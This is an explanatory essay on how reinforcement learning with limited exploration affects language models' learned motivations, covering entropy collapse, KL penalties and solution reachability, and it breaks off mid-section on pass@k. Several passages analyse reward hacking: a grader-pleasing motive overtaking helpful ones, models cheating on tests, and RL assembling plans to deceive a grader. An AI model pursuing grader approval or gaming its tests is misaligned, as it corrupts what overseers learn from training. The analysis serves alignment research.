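# Does reinforcement learning with little exploration make learned motivations conservative or brittle?

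## How reinforcement learning changes a language model, and what counts as exploration

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers apply it to language models that have already learned from a very large body of text. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the good ones. Reward can only strengthen something the model does at least occasionally, and language models in training often do much the same thing every time.

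Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained small coding models that earned a reward only when their program passed every unit test (an automatic check of what the program does). The models wrote eight programs for each problem. The version that had been trained the most on worked examples beforehand wrote eight nearly identical programs.

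Suppose such a model started with a disposition to write code that does what the user needs. On one view, RL leaves that disposition roughly unchanged, because the model never tried anything very different for the rewards to strengthen. On another view, the model ends up with a rigid routine that it keeps following after the tests, the tools or the user's needs have changed, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Both views start from the same narrow sampling, so choosing between them requires knowing what a training step does. It also requires knowing what "narrow" means, because researchers measure it in several ways that can give conflicting results.

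### From predicting text to passing tests

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. Predicting text about people requires some model of people. In its 2026 account of how assistants get their character, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares a pretrained model to a novelist, because continuing a story about a man torn between a friend and his own ambition requires representing what he wants. A pretrained model therefore already has the makings of many motivations, and these are the motivations that RL is claimed to preserve.

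In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers (supervised fine-tuning). Many then add preference tuning, in which a second model that has learned which answers people like provides the score. RL with verifiable rewards replaces that second model with a program that runs the unit tests or compares the final answer with the known one. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, writes that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and verifiable rewards teach judgment. The program that assigns these rewards checks the result but has no access to why the model produced it.

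In reinforcement learning, a model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible outputs in each situation. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from that policy during training.

### One training step, with eight attempts

A common RL method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. It samples a group of rollouts on one problem and compares them with each other. Say the group has eight, and two of them pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1 and six zeros, so the group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each rollout then gets an advantage:

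advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the two passing programs and lowers that of every token in the six failing ones, in proportion to these advantages. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other rollouts from the same prompt.

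Training applies the same score to every token in a rollout, so a pointless comment in a passing program is reinforced as much as the line that fixed the bug, and so is any habit of reasoning that appeared alongside them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) isolates this effect in a toy policy, a table of action probabilities trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but a trait that correlated with quality also became more common during training. A trait that no sampled action displayed could not become more or less common. This second result is exact for a table but holds only loosely for a neural network, because a network shares its parameters across situations and training on one problem can change behaviour on another.

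If all eight programs fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0. If all eight pass, the average is 1 and every advantage is again 0. In both cases, the group's rewards provide no training signal. GRPO would treat all eight passing programs the same even if five solved the problem honestly and three exploited a gap in the tests.

Such groups are common. If a model solves a given problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, a group of *g* attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − *p*)^*g* and succeeds entirely with probability *p*^*g*. At *p* = 0.25 and *g* = 8, about 10% of groups teach nothing. At *p* = 0.02 the figure is 85%. Aphale and Liu derive the expected variance of the rewards within a group,

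*p*(1 − *p*)(*g* − 1)/*g*,

and calculate that with groups of eight, most groups go silent once *p* drops below 0.083. Their most heavily fine-tuned model fell through that floor: in one run its success rate went from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200.

The formula describes a single problem, so an average success rate over many problems can hide a lack of learning. A model that always solves a quarter of its problems and never solves the rest has a healthy-looking average of 25%, but it learns from none of its groups of attempts. Near-identical attempts push a model towards this pattern.

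A problem provides no learning signal when every rollout is correct, just as when every rollout is wrong. The share of problems with only correct rollouts grew during training with *DAPO* (2025), a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. DAPO therefore discards groups of rollouts that are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This restores the learning signal, but only on problems that the model solves in some attempts and not in others.

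### Entropy and its collapse

The usual measure of how varied a model's choices are is entropy. For a set of options with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

If a model gives four possible next tokens a probability of 25% each, the entropy is −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If training moves the probabilities to 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the entropy drops to 0.17. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which here falls from 4 to about 1.2. Researchers usually average the entropy over all the tokens in a model's answers.

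Entropy collapse is the fall in this variety during RL, until the model's attempts are nearly alike. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, documented it in 11 base models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200. By step 800 both were more than 93% complete. Test performance *R* tracked entropy closely enough for a curve with two fitted constants:

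*R* = −*a* · *e*^*H* + *b*

Since *e*^*H* is the effective number of options, the curve implies that performance rises linearly as that number falls. At zero entropy, only one effective option remains, and performance stops rising at *b* − *a*. For one model family, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

Entropy and performance both level off early in training, so a good fit between them is, on its own, weak evidence that the model gains performance by losing entropy. Cui and colleagues got stronger evidence by restricting updates on the small set of tokens that drive entropy down fastest. Entropy stayed higher and the models ended up performing better, so the performance ceiling applies only to the unmodified training method. They also caution that the relation may not be universal, since other groups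 saw different entropy patterns with other models and data.

Cui and colleagues show that the change in entropy over one step is roughly proportional to the negative of the covariance between how likely an action already is and how much the update strengthens it. Entropy therefore falls when the answers a model is most likely to give also score above average, which is normal for a competent model. A rare answer that succeeds raises entropy, but only if the model samples it, and an approach with a 1% probability appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples.

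As a safeguard, many RL methods cap how far one update can raise a token's probability, typically at 20% above its old value. This reduces exploration further because the cap mainly restricts unlikely tokens. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a nominal cap of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Loosening the upper limit raised entropy and produced more diverse samples.

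Aphale and Liu's measurements show how much of the narrowness can predate RL. Their lightly fine-tuned model had seen its worked examples once, and its entropy fell from 0.078 to 0.049 nats by step 400 of RL. The heavily fine-tuned model had seen them almost six times, and its entropy fell from 0.018 to 0.004. The lightly fine-tuned model therefore had about four times the entropy of the other before RL and about twelve times after. These measurements cover only the first token of the answer, on the least varied of five test problems, and a model that opens every answer in the same format will have low entropy there even if the rest of its answer varies. The two models can still be compared, because both learned the same format. A stronger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, went through the same procedure and did not fail. It began with success rates of 35% to 41%, far above the 0.083 floor, and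 improved slightly.

Verma's book describes the most extreme case, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 280 real bugs from GitHub projects and rewarded only if the project's tests passed. Almost every attempt failed. Within 30 steps, entropy dropped from 0.42 to 0.03 and the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens. After five rounds of repairs to the training run, it stayed stable for 146 steps, but the model still fixed no more bugs than at the start because only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. Keeping entropy up prevents this kind of collapse but doesn't supply successes to learn from.

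Low entropy is an imperfect sign of failure in other ways too. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, treats some decline in entropy as healthy, because a model should become more certain of things that work. It counts a collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy comes with a plateau in reward. A collapsed agent may still produce long rollouts full of nearly identical searches. In the GRPO runs of *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), reward collapsed while entropy rose sharply, so training can become unstable without the model's choices narrowing. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that entropy measures how concentrated a model's choices are, not whether repeated sampling would ever produce a correct answer. For example, the entropies of Aphale and Liu's models differed by a factor of almost two before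 RL, yet each model could solve about 90% of the problems when given 64 tries.

### Distance from the starting model

Entropy describes one model at one moment. The claim that RL preserves what pretraining put there needs a comparison between two, and the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It asks how much more probable the trained model's outputs are under the trained model than under the starting model, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over what the trained model produces:

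*D*(trained ‖ start) = Σ *p*_trained(*y*) · ln [ *p*_trained(*y*) / *p*_start(*y*) ]

The sum is over possible outputs *y*, and it is zero when the two models give every output the same probability. Entropy and KL divergence can behave differently, as an example with four approaches to a coding problem shows.

| Probabilities before RL (%) | Probabilities after RL (%) | Entropy before | Entropy after | KL divergence |
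|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| 91, 3, 3, 3 | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 97, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 4.39 |

If a model already gives one answer most of the probability, RL can more than halve its entropy while barely changing its output distribution. RL can also move most of the probability from one answer to another, with no change in entropy but a very large KL divergence. Dropping options adds little to the KL divergence. If a model stops producing half of its former outputs (by probability) and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69. *Escaping Policy Contraction* (2026) therefore adds another measure, the share of the starting model's answers that keep a non-negligible probability after RL.

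The original GRPO objective subtracts a penalty for KL divergence, which ties the model to its starting point. Many later systems leave it out. *DAPO* dropped it, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its start anyway, and both Cui and colleagues and Aphale and Liu set it to zero in their main runs. If those models stayed close to where they began, RL's own tendency towards small changes may be the reason, since there was no explicit penalty. Including the penalty does not guarantee variety either. According to *SAGE* (2026), it can concentrate learning on the strategies that already dominated the starting model, and adding one to Aphale and Liu's collapsed model did not help.

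### Variety within a problem and variety across problems

"Little exploration" can describe two separate features of a training run. Exploration within a problem is how varied the model's attempts at the same task are. Variety across problems is how many different kinds of task and environment the training contains. For example, a model can train on thousands of unrelated software projects but take the same approach in all eight attempts at each, or train on a single puzzle but make eight wildly different guesses.

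Their effects on motivation may be opposite. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) give the reasoning in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which treats RL as selecting whatever internal patterns lead to rewarded behaviour. They suggest that many current models never tried cheating on their tests during RL, even though it would have been rewarded, so their behaviour stays closer to that of the pretrained model. With more exploration within each problem, a model would be more likely to find the cheat and be rewarded for it.

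Variety across training problems should make rigid routines rarer. If training uses only a few reward schemes, a model can do well with a separate rule of thumb for each. Those rules work less well in each unfamiliar environment, so adding environments leads RL to favour dispositions that work in many of them. However, one disposition that works in nearly every training environment is reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader will reward rather than what users or developers want. A developer who adds environments to reduce rigidity could therefore move the model further from its pretrained motivations. This argument is based on which dispositions RL would select for, and experiments still need to test it.

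The number of attempts per problem is a poor measure of either kind of variety. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text puzzles, keeping the total at 102,400 attempts. Nine in ten runs learned a useful but uncommon action with 4 attempts per problem. Only one in ten did with 256 attempts per problem on far fewer problems, because a second success on the same problem adds little to the first.

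### Motivation, conservative and brittle

Here, a motivation is an internal disposition that helps cause a model's behaviour across many situations. The word doesn't imply feelings. Mallen and Shlegeris define it more loosely, as a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will bring about some result, and their examples include wanting a closing bracket after an opening one. They use the term only to predict behaviour and make no claim about mechanisms inside the model. The stronger definition is useful because one behaviour can have several causes. For example, a coding model might pass its tests because it is disposed to give users working code, to make tests pass, or to produce whatever the grader rewards. As long as the tests are good, all three dispositions lead to the same program. *From Personas to Intentions*, an essay arguing for a science of model motivations, concludes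 that behaviour on ordinary inputs is too weak a guide, and that researchers need evidence from a model's internals and from situations designed so that the candidate motivations lead to different behaviour.

A motivation is conservative if, after RL, it is close to what the model had before. It is brittle if it is tied to the training conditions, so that it persists or produces the wrong behaviour when they change. A motivation can be both, because judging conservatism means comparing a model with its earlier self, while judging brittleness means comparing one model's behaviour in two situations.

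Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues showed how that happens in models trained on puzzle games. In these games a key opens a chest four times in five, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better bet. The researchers wrote the pretraining games, so they could control how often the switch to the hammer appeared in them. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer of the decisions that followed two failures, none of 90 RL runs learned to switch. Before RL, the models gave the hammer a probability of about 0.4% or less at that point, and RL reduced that probability by a quarter to a half.

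On that decision, the trained model behaves almost exactly as it did before RL, so its KL divergence there would suggest that it was well preserved. But it also keeps trying a key in a lock that the key no longer opens. This rigidity came from the pretraining games. RL had almost no successful switches to reward, so it didn't remove the rigidity and made it slightly worse.

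## The case that narrow exploration preserves pretrained motivations

Limited exploration looks like protection to someone worried about what RL might do to a model's values, because a model that rarely tries anything new can't move far from where pretraining left it. In a puzzle game, the same limit is a failure if it keeps the model from ever learning to pick up the hammer.

People who hold this view often contrast language models with older RL systems, which learned from scratch and were notorious for finding strategies nobody wanted. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, an essay on the safety value of staying near the starting model, borrows a story about a man who asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building. The machine gets her out by blowing up the building. The essay suggests that a language model trained with modern RL is less likely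 to do this, because training makes explosions likely only if the model has already tried something similar and been rewarded for it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in the discussion of his essay *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that a model can get goals from imitating human writing. A pretrained model may continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. This is only text prediction, but once the model can use tools, the same expectation can lead it to act towards a goal that came from human writing. Byrnes regards RL with verifiable rewards as a small change to a model built mostly by imitation.

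On this view, pretraining supplies the motives and RL mostly changes their proportions. The size of the change depends on the rewards, and one common form of RL has an exact formula for it.

### What RL with a KL penalty converges to

Suppose training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

*J*(π) = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability of output *y* before RL, π(*y*) is its probability after, *R*(*y*) is its reward, and β sets how strongly the penalty anchors the model to its start. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Add a term λ(Σ π(*y*) − 1), which forces the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero:

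*R*(*y*) − β(ln [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(*y*) gives

π*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own. The new probability is the old one times an exponential of the reward, so an output that starts at exactly zero stays there.

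Dividing the formula for one output *a* by the formula for another output *b* removes *Z*:

π*(*a*) / π*(*b*) = [π₀(*a*) / π₀(*b*)] · exp((*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*))/β)

If *a* and *b* earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and RL leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds however weak the penalty is. They consider it a defect, since a good but rare solution stays rare next to a common one that scores equally well. For preserving motivations, this is the formula's most useful property, because RL gives no advantage to either of two motives that the grader scores alike.

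Unequal rewards can shift the balance between motives. Suppose a coding model writes code to help the user in 66% of its attempts, writes code it would regard as good craftsmanship in 33%, and writes whatever it expects the grader to like in 1%. If the grader gives partial credit of 0.8 to every attempt from the two acceptable motives and 1.0 to every grader-pleasing attempt, the odds of the grader-pleasing motive grow by a factor of exp(0.2/β).

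| β | Growth in odds | Helping the user (%) | Craftsmanship (%) | Pleasing the grader (%) | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 66 | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 65.9 | 32.9 | 1.2 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 62.0 | 31.0 | 6.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 99.55 | 4.56 |

The two acceptable motives keep their two-to-one ratio in every row, but at β = 0.02 both have nearly vanished. The grader-pleasing motive reaches half of all attempts at β ≈ 0.044. Conservatism therefore depends on a strong penalty or equal rewards. Without either, a motive that began at 1% can end up driving almost all of the model's attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty, and at that value even a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 22,026.

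Narrow sampling adds some protection that the formula leaves out. The optimum assumes training can compare every possible output, but a real run learns only from the outputs it samples. Suppose the grader-pleasing motive had started at 1 in 100,000. At β = 0.02, its share at the optimum would be about 18%. But a run of 10,000 attempts would have roughly a 90% chance of never sampling it, and then no reward could reinforce it directly. Narrow sampling protects only against rare motives, since one that starts at 1% would appear about 100 times in the same run.

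### RL compared with supervised fine-tuning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how much of its existing abilities a model loses when it learns a new task. They trained the small language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning and others by RL, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on unrelated abilities such as general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and coding, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

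Training settings affect how much a model forgets, so the team trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old skills. With RL, performance on the new task rose while scores on old tasks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance only by losing old skills, and models trained on mathematics lost the most.

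The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. To study this when training runs to completion, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version in which a small network labeled images of handwritten digits. Any digit of the same parity as the one in the image counted as correct, so many solutions scored perfectly while lying at different distances from the starting network. A curve fitted to KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy version and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the toy network's weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

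Their measure averages over the starting model's outputs, whereas the KL divergence defined earlier averages over the trained model's. The difference matters when a model abandons a behaviour. If a model goes from a 50/50 split between two approaches to 99.9/0.1, the divergence is 0.69 nats by the earlier definition and 2.76 by theirs. In the digit experiment, both versions predicted forgetting well, at 96% and 93%.

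Forgetting depended on how far the trained model ended up from the starting model, not on whether it was trained with RL. In the toy experiment, the team could work out which correct labelling lay closest to the starting network, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. To find out why RL usually ends up close to the starting model, the team compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two were on-policy, meaning that the model learned from its own current outputs, and two used a fixed set of outputs from elsewhere. One method of each kind also learned from wrong answers. The on-policy methods matched the others' accuracy at a much smaller KL divergence, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

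There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. If we sample many outputs from a model and discard the failures, we are left with the model's distribution restricted to successes, which keep their relative probabilities. Of all the distributions that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, policy-gradient training (which includes GRPO) converges to the always-successful policy closest to the starting policy, among those the model can represent. The conditions include a finite set of outputs and pass-or-fail rewards.

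Applied to the coding model above, this gives a far milder result than the table. Suppose 0.8 is a pass rate instead of partial credit: attempts from the acceptable motives pass the tests 80% of the time, and grader-pleasing attempts always pass. Keeping only the successes gives the grader-pleasing motive a share of

0.01 / (0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01) = 1.25%.

The average rewards are the same as before, but the motive has hardly grown. An attempt to help the user also earns full marks if it passes the tests, so a model that can learn to make such attempts pass more often can raise its reward without changing what it is trying to do. If the tests require something no user would want, helpful code will keep failing, and the model can get a higher reward only by adopting a different motive. The conservative argument is therefore stronger the better a model's existing motives can produce what the grader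 rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how RL can preserve old behaviour, as it did in the experiment. A language model has many separate clusters of behaviour, and RL can shift the cluster it samples from on the new task without changing the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on outside data moves probability away from the old clusters to cover the new material. The result may still seem surprising, because fine-tuning pushes a model to cover everything in its training data, while RL lets it settle on any one region that scores well, which might seem more likely to displace old behaviour.

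In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert also cites a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues. Their models trained on compass directions and then had to navigate by left and right. RL raised accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. At least in that test, the model trained with RL was less brittle.

The language models in *RL's Razor* were small, and each learned one narrow task. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the link between KL divergence and forgetting holds for the largest models.

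### Which solutions the trained model can still reach

If RL only reweights what a model already samples, a trained model should be able to solve few problems that its starting version couldn't. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Invisible Leash*. A language model gives every possible text some positive probability, so deciding whether it "can" produce an answer requires a cutoff. They therefore define a model's empirical support as the set of correct answers whose probability exceeds a small threshold, chosen so that an answer above it would probably appear within a limited number of samples. For mathematics, they drew up to 8,192 samples per problem. With 8,192 samples, a correct answer with a probability of 0.04% has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

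A correct answer counts as kept if both the starting model and the trained model produce it, lost if only the starting model does, and gained if only the trained model does.

| Model after RL | Kept | Lost | Gained | Share of the starting model's answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 93% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 97% |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 98% |
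| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 99% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 99% |

Every model lost more answers than it gained, but both changes were small. ProRL is the most informative case because its developers designed the training to sustain exploration over a long run, but only 2% of the answers it could reach were new. Most of the gains were on tasks where the starting model already had the separate skills and RL taught it to combine them, or where it had some ability but didn't write its answers in the required format.

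These counts measure whether a model can still reach a correct answer, not how many ways it can reach one. A model that has lost nine of its ten strategies for a problem is still counted as able to solve it.

Byrnes uses arithmetic to show how reweighting can produce something that looks new. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the starting model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 1 in 10²⁰, so in practice it never will. If RL raises each step to 95%, the chance becomes 36%, even though RL has only strengthened steps the model was already taking 10% of the time.

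This fits the conservative view well for skills, but it raises a problem for safety, because RL could combine fairly ordinary steps in the same way into a long plan for deceiving a grader. The starting model would almost never have produced the whole plan, so evidence that RL had invented nothing new would provide little reassurance.

Wu and colleagues also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, using the same starting model and mathematics data, and RL looks less conservative in this comparison. The starting model could solve 1,256 problems across six mathematics tests. After RL, it could no longer solve 112 of them but could solve 48 new ones. After supervised fine-tuning, it lost 50 and gained 101. *RL's Razor* found the opposite, but it tested abilities unrelated to the training task, while Wu and colleagues tested the subject the models had trained on. Both results would make sense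 if RL leaves most of a model alone but narrows the part it trains. The motives active during training would then be the least protected, and for a coding assistant these include the ones that matter most.

All of these models are small by current standards. A commenter on Byrnes's essay guesses that RL merely steered pretrained skills in early reasoning models, and that this account explains less about newer ones.

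### How much of the network RL changes

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after RL or preference tuning. They found that between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters, the numbers in the network that training adjusts, hadn't changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When the researchers repeated two of the training runs and updated only the parameters that had changed the first time, they got almost exactly the same models. These results seemed to support the conservative view, since most of the pretrained network was unchanged.

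Later work undercut much of that interpretation. The models store their parameters in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's value. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that each step of RL computes changes for about 99% of the parameters, yet about 99% of the stored 16-bit values stay the same. RL uses very small learning rates, so most of the changes are small enough to be rounded away. They still accumulate in a more precise copy that the training software keeps. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that, for a 30-billion-parameter model, only 0.54% of the values in that copy stayed the same from one update to the next. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their own training in 32-bit precision, performance was identical, but they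 no longer found parameters that training had left unchanged.

The contrast with supervised fine-tuning has held up better. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measured it again with a check designed for the 16-bit format and found 36% to 92% of parameters unchanged after RL, against 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. They also think rounding is only part of the explanation. Five RL runs from one starting model, on different data and with different algorithms, changed many of the same parameters. In the layer they examined, the overlap between runs was typically about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give about 0.43. RL also disturbed the strongest directions in the weight matrices less than supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the structure of the pretrained network guides which parameters RL changes.

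RL seems to make smaller weight changes, but it makes them nearly everywhere in the network. The size of weight changes was a poor predictor of forgetting even in a toy network, so a small change is weak evidence that a particular motive was preserved.

### Training without a KL penalty

The formula for the optimum assumes an anchor, but *DAPO* and some later systems dropped it. Lambert names GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the 2026 models trained without one. His own group left the penalty out of TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, after finding that a small one made collapse less severe but lowered the reward.

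The RL runs in *RL's Razor* also had no KL penalty, and the models still stayed close to the base model. Zhu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a single on-policy update can move the model only a limited KL distance, even when β is zero. But that limit applies to each step relative to the one before, so the model could still move far over a long run.

An idealised case shows how the steps add up. Suppose each step maximises reward minus a penalty β_step for moving away from the *previous* policy. By the formula above, each step multiplies every probability by exp(*R*/β_step) and rescales, so after *n* steps

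π_n(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*n* · *R*(*y*)/β_step).

This is the same optimum as before with β = β_step/*n*. In the partial-credit example with β_step = 10, each step raises the odds of the grader-pleasing motive by only 2%, too little to notice, but the motive's share reaches 6.9% after 100 steps and 99.55% after 500. When the penalty isn't tied to the original model, longer training weakens the effective penalty for moving away from that model.

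*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the objective. Maximising average reward pushes a model to concentrate its outputs, and a KL penalty only opposes that pressure. Equal reward can stop the drift without a penalty. In the pass-or-fail version of the example, once every attempt passes, every GRPO advantage is zero and the motives stop changing. This may partly explain a run that Lambert presents as healthy, in which the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 was trained for about a million attempts with no penalty. Its KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

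So the missing penalty doesn't refute the conservative view, but it makes the view depend much more on the grader. If one of the sampled motives consistently scores higher than the others, and they can't catch up, nothing in the objective limits how much training strengthens it.

### From preserved outputs to preserved values

The inference for safety is that a model with good values before RL will keep them if RL changes it only a little. This gives developers a reason to focus on pretraining and early fine-tuning, and then to limit how much RL changes the model.

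The same mathematics also preserves bad values. A harmful motive that gets as much reward as the good ones keeps its share relative to them. One commenter on Byrnes's essay finds the pretraining anchor less comforting because the training text is very broad and probably includes sociopaths' notebooks and stories about deliberately strange aliens.

None of these experiments measured motives, which is a larger gap. Shenfeld and colleagues measured output probabilities and test scores, Wu and colleagues counted correct answers, and Mukherjee and colleagues compared parameters. The coding model above had labelled motives, but a real KL penalty applies only to text. Two motives that lead to identical text have zero KL divergence between them, so a model could swap one for the other without a penalty. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*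 describes RL as exploring motivations and actions at the same time, with the reward constraining the motivations much less than the actions.

Even a change of motive that shows in the text may add little to the KL penalty. A reply to *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It keeps the prose natural, but a model can still write long, well-formed paragraphs that lead naturally to the conclusion that it should cheat. Raising the chance of cheating at one decision from 1% to 99% adds about 4.5 nats of KL divergence. Over an answer of 5,000 tokens, that is less than 0.001 nats per token, so almost every sentence could remain as probable as it was before RL.

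Another commenter on Byrnes's essay questions whether the amount a model learns in pretraining is good evidence about its goals. Nearly all of a model's information may come from pretraining, but most of it concerns things like which pastry a particular bakery is known for. Goals and ways of reasoning might take very little information to specify, just as a working RL training script fits in about 500 lines of Python. RL could therefore change what a model is trying to do while leaving almost all of its knowledge intact. The commenter sees no reasonable bound on how quickly RL might dilute the good behaviour from earlier training. Byrnes replies that he can't derive one from first principles either, and points instead to how models have turned out so far.

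## The case that narrow exploration produces rigid behaviour

Even if RL barely changes the aims a model got from pretraining, it may leave the model with only one way of pursuing them. For example, a coding model might fix bugs by editing the function named in the error message, and do this in all eight of its attempts at every training problem. The edit usually passes the tests, so RL reinforces it. But "edit the named function" and "find the cause of the fault" both describe every successful attempt, so comparing the attempts' rewards doesn't favour one over the other. When the fault is actually in a configuration file, nothing in RL has taught the model to look there.

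Pretraining text contains many examples of programmers who look elsewhere when a fix fails, so a pretrained model already has alternatives before RL begins. The argument that narrow exploration produces rigid behaviour is therefore strongest if RL also weakens those alternatives.

### How the likelier method pulls ahead

With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the ratio between two equally rewarded methods unchanged. That formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, and ordinary training steps can change the ratio along the way. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trace the effect to the contribution that an output *y* makes to an average update:

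*A*(*y*) · π(*y*) · ∇ ln π(*y*)

Here *A*(*y*) is the advantage, and the last term is the direction in parameter space that makes *y* more likely. The middle factor is the output's current probability, which appears because RL learns only from outputs the model samples. A method the model uses 60% of the time gets reinforced three times as often as an equally good one it uses 20% of the time.

A toy policy shows how this adds up. It chooses among three approaches to a problem, each with an adjustable score, and the probability of each approach is proportional to *e* raised to its score. Two approaches are correct and start at 60% and 20%, and a wrong one starts at 20%. If training takes small steps, each following the average update, until the wrong approach falls to 1%, the correct ones end at about 90% and 9%. Their ratio rises from 3:1 to about 10:1, although both receive the same reward.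 Discarding the failures and keeping the successes in proportion would have left the ratio at 3:1.

### Pass@k and the solutions that disappear

To find out whether real models lose solutions this way, researchers usually measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts solves a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

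Consider a model that solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and another that always solves five of them and never solves the rest. The second looks far better at pass@1, with 50% against 5%. At pass@128 the first scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%. In practice, researchers draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* samples would contain at least one of them:

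1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

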